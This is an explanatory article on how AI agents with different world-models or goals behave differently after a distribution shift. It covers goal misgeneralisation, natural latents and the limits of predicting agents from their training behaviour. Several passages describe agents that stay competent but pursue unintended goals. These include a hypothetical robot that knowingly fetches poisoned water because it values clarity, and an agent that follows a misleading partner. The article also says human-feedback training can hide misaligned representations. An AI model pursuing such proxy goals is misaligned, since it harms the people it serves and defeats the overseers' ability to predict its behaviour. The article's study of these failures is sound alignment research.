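# How agents with different world-models come to pursue different goals when the environment changes

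## Agents, world-models and changed environments

In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is a system that chooses its actions to bring about certain outcomes. People are agents, as are robots and programs that pursue a target. Two agents can behave alike in familiar conditions even if they model the world differently or have different goals. When the environment changes, they may begin to behave differently. This matters for AI because developers train a system under one set of conditions and deploy it under others, where they have never observed its behaviour.

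### How an agent chooses

The standard account of choice has two parts. A world-model is the agent's internal account of how the world works, from which it predicts what its actions will do. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For every available action the agent predicts the possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total:

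EU(a) = Σ P̂(o | do(a)) · U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the outcomes, and the hat on P̂ marks a probability that comes from the agent's own world-model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume an agent that maximises expected utility inside its own model, and they see no reason in principle to expect that model to match reality. They call an agent grounded in an environment when its beliefs about the effects of its decisions there are correct, so an agent can be grounded in its training environment and badly wrong about a new one.

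Bellot and colleagues use beliefs and goals to describe an AI system's behaviour, and make no claim about what goes on inside the system. In a few systems, however, the two are separate pieces of software. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give the example of PlaNet, a 2018 agent that learned one model of how situations follow from actions and another of how much reward each situation brings. PlaNet generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward, and refines its plan accordingly. A single neural network without this division might do something similar implicitly, but Ngo and colleagues treat the extent to which existing networks do so as an open question.

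### The water example

Suppose a household robot fetches drinking water. Its owner assigns utility 1 to a glass of safe water, 0 to no water, and −10 to a glass of unsafe water. The robot can fill a glass at the tap or return without water. During training, the water sometimes carried sediment, which made it cloudy and unsafe. Nothing else made the water unsafe, so clear water was always safe. The robot learned to fill the glass when the water looked clear and not when it looked cloudy, which maximized the owner's utility during training.

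A world-model for this kitchen needs an ontology, the set of variables and concepts it uses to describe things. This ontology might include sediment, lead, clarity and safety. Clarity is an observable for the robot, a variable it sees directly when it decides. Lead is a latent variable, one the robot must infer.

Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer and the time. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) illustrates this with Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. A lead sensor would likewise make lead observable to the robot. Two agents with the same observables can still infer different things. In another example from the paper, a drone streams its laser measurements to a human operator,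 who sees every point but cannot interpret them.

A causal model adds to the variables the mechanisms that produce each one from the others. In the kitchen, sediment makes the water cloudy, and either sediment or lead makes it unsafe. With M for sediment, L for lead, C for clarity and S for safety, the probability of any combination is a product with one factor per mechanism:

P(M, L, C, S) = P(M) · P(L) · P(C | M) · P(S | M, L)

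A purely statistical model would show only that clarity and safety are correlated. A causal model also shows what would happen under an intervention, which replaces one mechanism with another. For example, do(L=1) denotes an intervention that sets lead to 1, regardless of what would normally determine it.

### Shifts as interventions

A distribution shift is a change between the conditions an agent trained in and those it later meets. Suppose the pipes corrode and lead dissolves into the water supply. Lead was never present in training, so P(L=1) was 0. Now it is always present, so do(L=1) replaces the factor P(L), while the other three factors stay the same. The probability that clear water is safe, P(S=1 | C=1), falls from 1 to 0, which means the robot's preferred cue no longer indicates safety. The mechanisms that determine clarity and safety have not changed. The two were correlated in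 training only because lead never varied.

Most shifts are milder than this. For example, lead might turn up on three days in ten. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) describes such changes with a table of switching probabilities. Each row is for one value the variable would have taken without the intervention, and lists the probability that the intervention turns it into each possible value. Here the row for "no lead" has 0.7 for no lead and 0.3 for lead. The paper proves that for any two distributions of a variable given its causes, some table of this kind turns the first into the second. Any such change therefore counts as an intervention on the variable.

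The table need not be unique. Suppose a fair coin changes so that it lands heads three times in four. The change might have turned half the tails into heads, or it might have turned all the tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Someone who knows only the frequencies before and after cannot tell which happened.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, extend the point from one variable to the whole environment. An intervention can force the environment into any single state, and a random mixture of such interventions can produce any distribution over states. Richens and Everitt name two exceptions. One is a change in the set of variables itself, as when the household installs a water softener with its own settings. The other is selection bias, as when the robot encounters only glasses that someone has already inspected.

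A shift does not always change the right action. If lead is present with probability p and nobody can test for it, filling a clear glass has expected utility (1 − p) · 1 + p · (−10), or 1 − 11p. If lead is present three days in ten, the expected utility is −2.3, and the robot should come back without water. If lead is present one day in twenty, the expected utility is 0.45, so filling the glass is still right, and a robot that knows nothing about lead does as well as one that does.

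### Different causes of the same mistake

In the earlier case where lead is always present, three robots that all passed the same training each fill the glass and bring it to the owner.

The mistaken robot wants safe water. Its world-model contains the rule that clear water is always safe, so it predicts a utility of 1 and acts on that prediction. It was grounded while it trained in the kitchen, because the rule never failed there. The clarity-seeking robot has a correct world-model and predicts that the water will harm its owner, but its utility function rewards clear water and gives no weight to harm. The robot without the concept of safety has a world-model that covers only clarity, temperature and the way to the tap, so its utility function can rank outcomes only in those terms.

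| Robot | Forecast for the leaded water | What its utility function rewards | Effect of learning that the water contains lead, and that lead is poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | Clear, therefore safe | Safe water | It leaves the glass |
| Clarity-seeking | Clear and unsafe | Clear water | None |
| Without the concept | Clear | Clear water | None, until it has a variable for safety and a utility function that uses it |

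The robot without the concept cannot represent the shift as an intervention, because its model has no factor for lead that an intervention could replace. Dissolved lead also does not change how the water looks, so the camera registers nothing new. Friedl and colleagues call such cases ontology mismatch and exclude them by assuming that the agent's model and the true one share the same variables.

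### Telling the failures apart

A robot can also fail after a shift by losing competence, as when a plumber fits a new tap handle and the robot, which has practised only on the old one, drops the glass. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show this failure and a quite different one in the same agent. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained beside an expert bot that always took that order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before and followed its partner from sphere to sphere. Its reward fell far below zero, which the agent could observe. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

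The behaviour with the anti-expert is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent after a shift but acts as if pursuing a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues attribute to the agent the goal of following its partner, but an agent that wants the right order and has a fixed belief that partners know it would take the same path. The falling reward counts against this second reading but does not rule it out, since the agent may never have learned to treat low reward as evidence about its partner. Shah and colleagues' definition does not settle which reading is right, because it depends on whether the behaviour can be viewed as doing well at some other task and requires no internal representation of a goal.

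By that test, the mistaken robot and the clarity-seeking robot look the same, since both are expert at fetching clear water. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) suggests a finer division, in which capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. The mistaken robot's error would then be one of capability. But the paper's formal test also considers only behaviour, by checking whether the agent's path looks more like that of a reward maximiser than that of an unoptimised device. The mistaken robot would pass this test as a competent pursuer of the wrong reward.

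*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) notes that in real settings a wrong goal may often lead to a failure of capability as well, which makes the two even harder to tell apart. A robot that cares only about clarity might spend so long comparing glasses that it just seems broken. The review describes this as somewhat reassuring, because nobody is likely to deploy a system that fails so visibly.

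The cause of a failure still matters, because a fix for one kind can make another worse. Practice on new handles would fix the clumsy robot, and information about lead would fix the mistaken one. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent with separate models of the world and of reward. Improving its world-model should reduce its loss of competence, but if its reward model is biased, the agent will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a better map of the plumbing would help the clarity-seeking robot reach clear but poisonous water more reliably.

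Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a loss of capability, since a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can only cause accidents. The mistaken robot fits this contrast awkwardly because it wants safe water but competently delivers poison. Unlike the clarity-seeking robot, it has a reason to look for its own error, since finding out about the lead would help it achieve its goal.

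### Divergence and misalignment

In psychology, *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Divergence is a difference in how two agents judge the same object, and misalignment is a difference in how they represent it. (In AI safety, "misalignment" usually means the pursuit of unintended goals.) Researchers can measure divergence from a single judgement. For example, the divergence between Galileo and Pope Urban VIII over whether the sun is the centre of the universe is the difference between the probabilities they gave to that claim. Measuring misalignment takes more work. Researchers typically ask each agent how similar various pairs of things are, then check whether the two patterns of similarity match.

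Divergence includes differences in both values and beliefs, so this is not a contrast between the two. The mistaken robot diverges from its owner over whether the glass is safe. The clarity-seeking robot agrees that the glass is unsafe but diverges over whether to fetch it. The robot without the concept is misaligned with its owner regardless of what they say about a particular glass.

Either kind of disagreement can occur without the other. Early sun-centred and earth-centred models gave similar predictions of where the planets would appear in the sky, so Galileo and the Pope would have agreed on the date of the next eclipse. The published version of the paper (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) adds a case about compulsory vaccination. Two people may both believe that scientific research produced the vaccines and still disagree about a mandate because one of them distrusts academic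 research. Comparing only their beliefs about where the vaccines came from would miss this difference in trust.

More evidence does not always lead people with different theories to agree. Astronomers on both sides knew that the stars keep the same apparent size all year. One side took this to show that the earth stays at an equal distance from the stars, and the other that the stars are too far away for the earth's orbit to make a visible difference. The phases of Venus could separate the theories because each theory predicted different phases. Similarly, every glass in the training kitchen fit the robots' different world-models, but leaded water can separate those models because their predictions about it differ.

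Oktar and colleagues see the same weakness in training by human feedback, which rewards a language model for outputs that people approve of. This training reduces divergence, but it can leave a misaligned representation in place and make it harder to detect.

Even so, a different representation need not cause harm. One person might experience red as another experiences green, and the two would still cooperate without trouble as long as both found red closer to purple than to green. They would agree even about colours that neither had seen before. The three robots also agreed with their owner on every glass in training, but that agreement ended when a trace of lead first appeared. Which differences between world-models remain harmless when the environment changes?

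## World-models that differ but can be translated

The simplest harmless difference is a difference in units. Suppose the household robot also makes tea, and its owner wants the tea no hotter than 60 °C. The robot stores temperatures in Fahrenheit, but it can convert them to Celsius with C = (F − 32) / 1.8, so the owner's limit is 140 °F on the robot's scale. The robot and its owner will agree about every cup, even in a kitchen that neither has seen, because the formula follows from the definitions of the two scales.

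Other re-encodings mix variables together. One agent might describe a running tap by the flow of hot water and the flow of cold, and another by the total flow and the share that is hot. The two descriptions have no variable in common, but either can be calculated from the other. Ziyin and Chuang prove a similar result for a simplified type of neural network, the embedded deep linear network. Two such networks can differ in width, depth and training data, yet a standard training method leads them to representations that differ at most by a rotation, which mixes the coordinates but loses no information. The proof also suggests at least six ways to break the match, and how closely the representations of networks in practical use converge has to be measured.

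A translation needs to run in only one direction. Let z stand for the robot's variables and v for the variable its owner cares about. If some function g gives v = g(z), the robot can work out the owner's expected utility without having v in its ontology:

EU(a) = Σ P̂(z | do(a)) · U(g(z))

The sum runs over the values of z. If the robot's predictions are right, the sum gives the same ranking of actions as the owner's variables would. For example, the owner may care only whether the tea is too hot to drink. The robot can compute that from its thermometer reading, although nobody could recover the reading from knowing only whether the tea is too hot.

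Such a function can also work by accident. In the training kitchen, clarity determined safety only because there was no lead. So a difference between world-models is harmless only if the translation still works after the environment changes.

### Same predictions, different variables

The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that behaviour could settle how to translate between two ways of describing the world. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since the two always appear together. Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation holds that even a complete record of what the speakers say and do would fit several incompatible translations.

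*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a related problem in Quine's later work, that two models can make the same testable predictions with radically different internal structures. For example, Alice believes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Bob models the flips as draws from an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". After each random draw, the ball is returned along with a new ball of the same kind. After n flips with h heads, both agents give the next flip a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2) of landing heads. They therefore assign the same probability to every sequence of flips, but Bob's world-model has no variable for the coin's bias.

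Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that concepts usually match. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things it could plausibly mean. Engineers can merge separate neural networks and get one that works. This evidence doesn't guarantee a match in a new case, so Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee one.

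### Conditions that guarantee a translation

Their setup has two agents, also called Alice and Bob, who each explain some observables X with their own latent variables. They assign the same probability to every value of X but may disagree about things outside X. They also agree on how to split X into two parts, X1 and X2, such as measurements taken in two places.

Each agent's latent variable Λ must account for everything that connects the two parts. This is the mediation condition:

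P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ)

An agent that knows Λ learns nothing more about X2 by looking at X1. In Alice's model of the coin, the bias mediates between one batch of flips and the next. The condition is about each agent's beliefs, so it does not matter whether the world contains a variable like Λ.

The redundancy condition requires that either part alone is enough to determine the latent:

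Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

For example, someone can tell the colour of a bicycle from any of several small patches of a photograph of it. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, knowing the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the state of a distant one. A physicist who tracked only the positions and speeds of molecules could still compute the temperature from them.

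The central theorem states that if Bob's latent mediates between X1 and X2, and Alice's latent is redundant across them, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. To prove the exact case, suppose Bob knows the value of his latent, but Alice's could still be either "hot" or "cold". By mediation, X1 and X2 are independent given Bob's latent, so X1 could indicate "hot" while X2 indicated "cold". But redundancy rules that out, because X1 and X2 always indicate the same value of Alice's latent. Alice's latent can therefore have only one value for each value of Bob's. The proof requires the agents to agree on predictions, since otherwise Bob might consider a mismatch between X1 and X2 possible.

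If Alice's latent is natural, she can compute it from any mediating latent that Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 and X2 are independent given X1, and he could use X2 for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. So among latents that mediate, the natural ones are exactly those with a guaranteed translation. Others may still be translatable, depending on which latent Bob uses.

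When both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures. When only Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, but Bob's may contain extra detail that can't be recovered from Alice's.

In a discussion of *Natural Latents* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the converse has to assume that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise it could be a constant, which is trivially a function of anything. Another reader considered a human whose concept is redundant and an AI whose latent mediates. These conditions are enough for the central theorem, so the human could in principle work out the concept's value from the AI's latent without seeing the observables.

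### A worked example with coin flips

Real data rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure, in bits of entropy, how far a latent is from satisfying them. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, then knowing Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

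In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, in effect the side that came up more often. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is 0. The median is only approximately redundant, because the two batches sometimes have different medians. If Carol sees only the second batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

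A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03. If the bias is within 0.03 of one half, the median is almost equally likely to be either value, so its uncertainty is about one bit. Biases that close to one half make up about 6% of the range. Elsewhere the median is almost certain, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

By the theorem, once the bias is known, at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median remains. Wentworth and Lorell leave a tighter bound as an exercise. Because the first batch determines its own median exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The remaining uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

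Bob's urn is a mediator too. After the first batch, its contents record how many heads came up, and his predictions for the second batch depend on nothing else. The contents also determine the first median exactly, but not the bias in Alice's model, since 700 heads could easily come from a bias of 0.69 or 0.71. Someone who cares which side comes up more often can therefore get the answer from either model, but someone who cares about the exact bias cannot get it from Bob's.

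The median is not a natural latent, because it fails the mediation condition. A first batch with 900 heads has the same median as one with 600, but the two lead to very different predictions for the second batch. The median can still be translated, because the central theorem requires the concept being computed to satisfy only the redundancy condition.

### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent requires that some feature of X1 always equals some feature of X2, and that X1 and X2 are independent given that feature. Suppose the robot fills two glasses from the same tap. Sediment is in the water supply a quarter of the time and makes both glasses cloudy. Each glass also has a separate 50% chance of containing bubbles. The table gives the probability of each combination.

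| First glass | Second: clear, still | Second: clear, bubbly | Second: cloudy, still | Second: cloudy, bubbly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, still | 3/16 | 3/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear, bubbly | 3/16 | 3/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloudy, still | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Cloudy, bubbly | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The possible combinations form two blocks. The block can be identified from either glass alone, and within a block the bubbles in one glass give no information about the other glass. Whether there is sediment in the supply is therefore an exact natural latent.

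The example works only because some combinations have zero probability. If a dirty glass could occasionally make clean water look cloudy, every combination would have a nonzero probability. A feature that always matched across the two glasses would then have to take the same value in every case, so it would carry no information. This is why most interesting natural latents, including the temperature of a gas, are approximate.

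A hidden quantity can affect several things we observe without any of them revealing its exact value. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives the example of a room whose temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person gets goose pimples. Given the temperature, the two signs are independent. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity like this temperature a stochastic natural latent. Whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs up may also be a deterministic natural latent, but only if goose pimples appear over roughly the same range.

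The 2025 post claimed to prove that every approximate stochastic natural latent comes with a deterministic one whose error is about nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He had developed it with language models and checked it with the proof-verification program Lean. It shows that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic one's. Readers soon reduced this constant to 698 and then to 96, and one of them reported a proof that it cannot be lower than about 1.948.

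The size of the constant matters in practice. With a constant of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 0.96 bits. That is almost no guarantee for a yes-or-no concept, which carries at most one bit of information. If the true constant is about 2, as Lorell's experiments suggest, the same stochastic latent would guarantee a deterministic one with an error of at most about 0.02 bits.

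A natural latent is a single variable shared by all parts of the data, but a world-model contains many concepts that apply to different, overlapping parts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers this more general case. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) illustrates it with 36 points that form four clusters, which in turn form two groups. A good model has a variable for the centre of each cluster, another for the centre of each group, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. The theory labels each latent by the observations it helps to produce. If two agents organise their latents perfectly by the theory's standard, each latent in one model is a function of the corresponding latent in the other model and the broader latents above that one. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. The general guarantee is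 weaker because information may be at a different level in the other agent's model.

Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, acknowledges that the existing examples are rather artificial and describes cases where concepts do not match one to one. One is a random walk, in which a walker steps left or right at random. One agent might summarise the walk by the walker's position at certain times, and another by its position at different times. Each variable in one summary then depends on a few variables in the other. A similar case is a scene with a tree. If the branches are not much smaller than the tree, an agent may need information about a branch to work out the shape of the whole tree, so the concepts of branch and tree are hard to separate.

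### Finding and using a translation

Knowing that a translation exists is not enough to find it. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. If Bob stores X1 as raw camera images, any concept that can be read from those images, such as "cat", is a function of his latent, but computing it may require all the work of recognising objects. In the LessWrong discussion, Wentworth warned that anyone trying to apply the results directly to large language models is probably deeply confused.

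A translation also doesn't give an agent a reason to use it. The clarity-seeking robot has the same variable for safety as its owner, so it needs no translation, but it still brings poisoned water because its utility function doesn't depend on that variable.

### Translations after a shift

An exact translation stays exact when an agent receives ordinary evidence. Learning something about X rules out some possibilities but cannot make an impossible combination possible, so features that always matched before will still match. An intervention can create combinations that never occurred before, and the theorem does not cover those.

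*A visual guide to natural latents* has an example of how this can matter. In a field of short red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers, Alice defines a tulip as a flower under 1 metre tall that reflects light of 650 to 750 nanometres. Bob has the concept of a "Snark", a flower under 1.2 metres tall that reflects 640 to 756 nanometres. Both definitions cover the same flowers in this field. But if a new fertiliser made some of the red flowers grow to 1.1 metres, an AI that had learned Bob's concept would count flowers that Alice's definition excludes. The guide uses the example of painting all the tulips blue to make the same point, that a latent is natural only relative to a particular set of data.

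In the kitchen example, lead in the water makes the translation fail in a different way. Lead does not change how the water looks, so the table of probabilities for the two glasses stays the same, and two agents can still agree on everything they see. Sediment is still a natural latent, and any mediating model still determines it. But the owner cares about safety, which the absence of sediment no longer guarantees. A reader in the LessWrong discussion raised the general problem that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings do not determine. Researchers also disagree about how far human values depend on natural concepts.

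A shift can also end the agreement on predictions. If Alice knows that the pipes have corroded and Bob does not, they will expect different results from a lead test. The theorem holds under small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth acknowledged in the same discussion that it can fail when the agents disagree slightly about the observables. This limits how well it applies to an AI that predicts better than people do. If the theorem held despite such disagreements, even a far more capable AI would need variables that approximately determine human concepts wherever its predictions were only slightly better. Wentworth said that a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data, does hold despite them.

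Two models that agree perfectly about observables when nobody interferes may still disagree when someone does. Suppose someone places the coin heads up by hand 1,000 times and then flips it normally. In Bob's model, each forced result adds another "heads" ball to the urn, so his probability of heads on the next flip is 1,001/1,002. In Alice's model, the forced results are irrelevant to the coin's bias, so her probability is still one half.

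## Different causal models behind the same behaviour

Alice and Bob disagreed about the coin once someone had placed it by hand, but neither had to make a decision. When agents have to act, a disagreement like this can lead them to opposite choices. Even if they share a utility function and correctly predict the effect of every action in training, they may still disagree about causes that always occurred together in training.

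### A medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease, treatment 0 and treatment 1. Its utility Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure also matters, and the variable Z is 1 when it is good and 0 when it is poor. Each patient belongs to one of five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The type stands for everything else that affects blood pressure and recovery, such as fitness and attitudes to health. Without interference, types 1 and 4 have good blood pressure and types 2, 3 and 5 have poor blood pressure.

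Here are two causal models of who recovers.

| Model | Treatment | Types it cures when Z = 1 | Types it cures when Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 4 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Model 1 | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |

The models look very different, but much of the table describes combinations that never occur in training. Types 1 and 4 always have Z = 1, and the other types always have Z = 0. Under Model 1, for example, treatment 0 would cure a type 1 patient with poor blood pressure, but no such patient exists. Keeping only the combinations that occur gives the training data.

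| Type | Z | Model 1, treatment 0 | Model 1, treatment 1 | Model 2, treatment 0 | Model 2, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Not cured | Cured | Not cured | Cured |
| 2 | 0 | Not cured | Cured | Not cured | Cured |
| 3 | 0 | Cured | Not cured | Cured | Not cured |
| 4 | 1 | Cured | Cured | Cured | Cured |
| 5 | 0 | Not cured | Not cured | Not cured | Not cured |

The two models make the same prediction for every patient. Treatment 0 cures two of the five patient types, for an expected utility of 0.4, and treatment 1 cures three, for 0.6. An agent with either model correctly prefers treatment 1. No amount of further data from the same hospital would distinguish the two models.

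Now the hospital uses the system for patients who also take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure good. This intervention, do(Z = 1), does not change the mechanism for recovery, so the Z = 1 column of the first table applies to all five types. Under Model 1, the expected utility is 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1. Under Model 2, it is 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1. The agent with Model 1 therefore stays with treatment 1, and the agent with Model 2 switches to treatment 0.

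At least one of them is making a serious mistake. If Model 1 is true, the agent that switched cures 20% of its patients when it could have cured 80%. If Model 2 is true, the agent that stayed cures 40% when it could have cured 80%. But both agents want their patients to recover, so their goals have not diverged. Showing them how patients on the second drug respond would make them agree again.

Both agents were grounded in the training hospital, because for each treatment they assigned the right probability to every combination of blood pressure and recovery. But grounding covers only the effects of an agent's own decisions, and those never included setting a patient's blood pressure.

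The results from patients who already had good blood pressure do not settle the matter. Treatment 1 cured all of them and treatment 0 cured half, but those patients were all of types 1 and 4. The second drug gives good blood pressure to types 2, 3 and 5 as well, and under Model 2 all three respond to treatment 0 and none to treatment 1.

### What an observer can predict

Each agent knows what it will do. The uncertainty belongs to an observer, such as a developer, who has seen only training behaviour and does not know which model the agent has. Bellot and colleagues ask how much such an observer can still predict. Their central quantity is the preference gap, the difference in expected utility between two decisions after the shift, calculated in the agent's own model:

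Δ = E[Y | do(Z=1), treatment 1] − E[Y | do(Z=1), treatment 0]

The gap is 0.6 under Model 1 and −0.4 under Model 2. The agent chooses treatment 1 when the gap is positive and treatment 0 when it is negative.

An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every causal model that fits the training data makes some other decision better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. With only two treatments, the two conditions are equivalent. With a hundred possible actions, weak predictability might be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous ones.

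In the medical example, the observer can find the smallest and largest possible values of the gap by splitting the patients into two groups. Types 1 and 4 already have Z = 1, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 cures both types, adding 0.4 to its expected utility, and treatment 0 cures only one of them, adding 0.2. Nobody has seen the other 60% of patients with good blood pressure. In the worst case for treatment 1, which is Model 2, it cures none of them and treatment 0 cures them all, so the gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the best case, treatment 1 cures them all and treatment 0 cures none, so the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

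Bellot and colleagues report these results as two lower bounds. Treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 is at least −0.4, and treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 is at least −0.8. With no data, both would be −1. Observing the agent has narrowed the possibilities, but since both bounds are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Their first theorem generalises this calculation. Let c be what the agent sees when it decides, z the value that the intervention forces, and P_d the probabilities observed in training when the agent takes decision d. Write s_d for P_d(c, z), the share of training cases that showed both c and z, and m_d for the average utility in those cases. Write u_d for 1 − P_d(z), the share of cases that did not show z. Utility lies between 0 and 1. For a grounded agent, the lowest expected utility that d could have after the shift is

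L(d) = m_d · s_d / (s_d + u_d)

and the highest that another decision d* could have is

H(d*) = (m_d* · s_d* + u_d*) / (s_d* + u_d*)

The agent is weakly predictable in context c if and only if L(d) − H(d*) > 0 for some pair of decisions. L is calculated by assuming that the cases in which training did not show the forced value would all turn out badly, and H by assuming that they would all turn out well. If the inequality fails for every pair, an observer cannot exclude any decision from the same data, because for each decision some causal model fits the data and makes that decision at least as good as the alternatives.

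If the agent sees nothing about the patient before deciding, both denominators equal 1 and the condition becomes

P_d(z, Y=1) − P_d*(z, Y=1) > 1 − P_d*(z)

The advantage d showed in cases like the new environment must be larger than the share of cases unlike it. In the hospital, treatment 1 showed an advantage of 0.2 and the unseen share is 0.6, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. Suppose instead that a larger share p of the training patients had had good blood pressure, with the same cure rates among them. The advantage would be p/2 and the unseen share 1 − p, so the observer could rule out treatment 0 once p was above two thirds. The agent therefore becomes predictable when the new condition was already common in training.

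The observer also needs data on every decision, including those the agent considers worse. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that the agent did some exploring before it settled on a policy.

### More environments and vaguer shifts

Training in several environments narrows the bounds. Suppose the new patients will have both good blood pressure and good cholesterol. In the original hospital, 40% of patients have good blood pressure and, independently, 50% have good cholesterol, so the agent sees how the treatments work when both are good in only 20% of patients. If it has also trained in a clinic that gave everyone the blood pressure drug, it sees this in half of that clinic's patients, and the unseen share falls from 80% to 50%.

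Bellot and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. It requires the agent to be grounded in every environment, each of which may already have forced some of the variables that the new shift will force. For every pairing of environments, the observer calculates L(d) from one and H(d*) from the other, then keeps the pairing that gives the largest difference. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if that difference is positive for some pair of decisions.

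Vague information about the shift has the opposite effect. A developer might tell the agent that blood pressure will work differently in the new population, but not how. The third theorem proves that the observer then cannot rule out any decision in any context, whatever the training data. The preference gap for any pair of decisions could be as low as −1, the same as if nobody had observed the agent.

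Knowing something about the result of the shift helps predict the agent's behaviour, even if the cause stays unknown. In another version of the example, the system moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have Z = 1, compared with 40% in training. For patients with Z = 1, treatment 1's advantage is at least −0.55, while the bound for treatment 0 remains −1. These bounds are not tight, so the agent might be more predictable than they suggest.

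The table collects the bounds for the medical example. A number closer to zero means the observer knows more.

| What the observer knows | Lowest advantage of treatment 1 | Lowest advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is grounded and the shift is do(Z=1) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent is approximately grounded and the shift is do(Z=1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The agent pursues a close proxy for recovery and the shift is do(Z=1) | −0.64 | −0.82 |
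| The agent is grounded, and Z = 1 in 90% of the new patients for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| The agent is grounded, and Z will change in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

Approximate grounding here means the agent's probability for any event in training may be off by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated these bounds by sampling random distributions close to the true one. Moving 0.1 of probability for each treatment in the least favourable direction gives slightly lower values of −0.6 and −0.9.

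In the proxy case, the agent maximises health by its own definition instead of recovery. The observer knows only that the agent counts a recovered patient as healthy at least 90% of the time. Even at 100%, the bound for treatment 1 would be −0.6, below the original −0.4, because the agent could still count any number of unrecovered patients as healthy. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's definition relates to recovery, both bounds fall to −1.

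Assumptions about causal structure can tighten the bounds again. For example, the observer might have reason to think that among equally fit patients, those whose good blood pressure comes from a drug respond just like those who have it naturally. This assumption can't be learned from the training data, so it would have to come from another source, such as medical knowledge.

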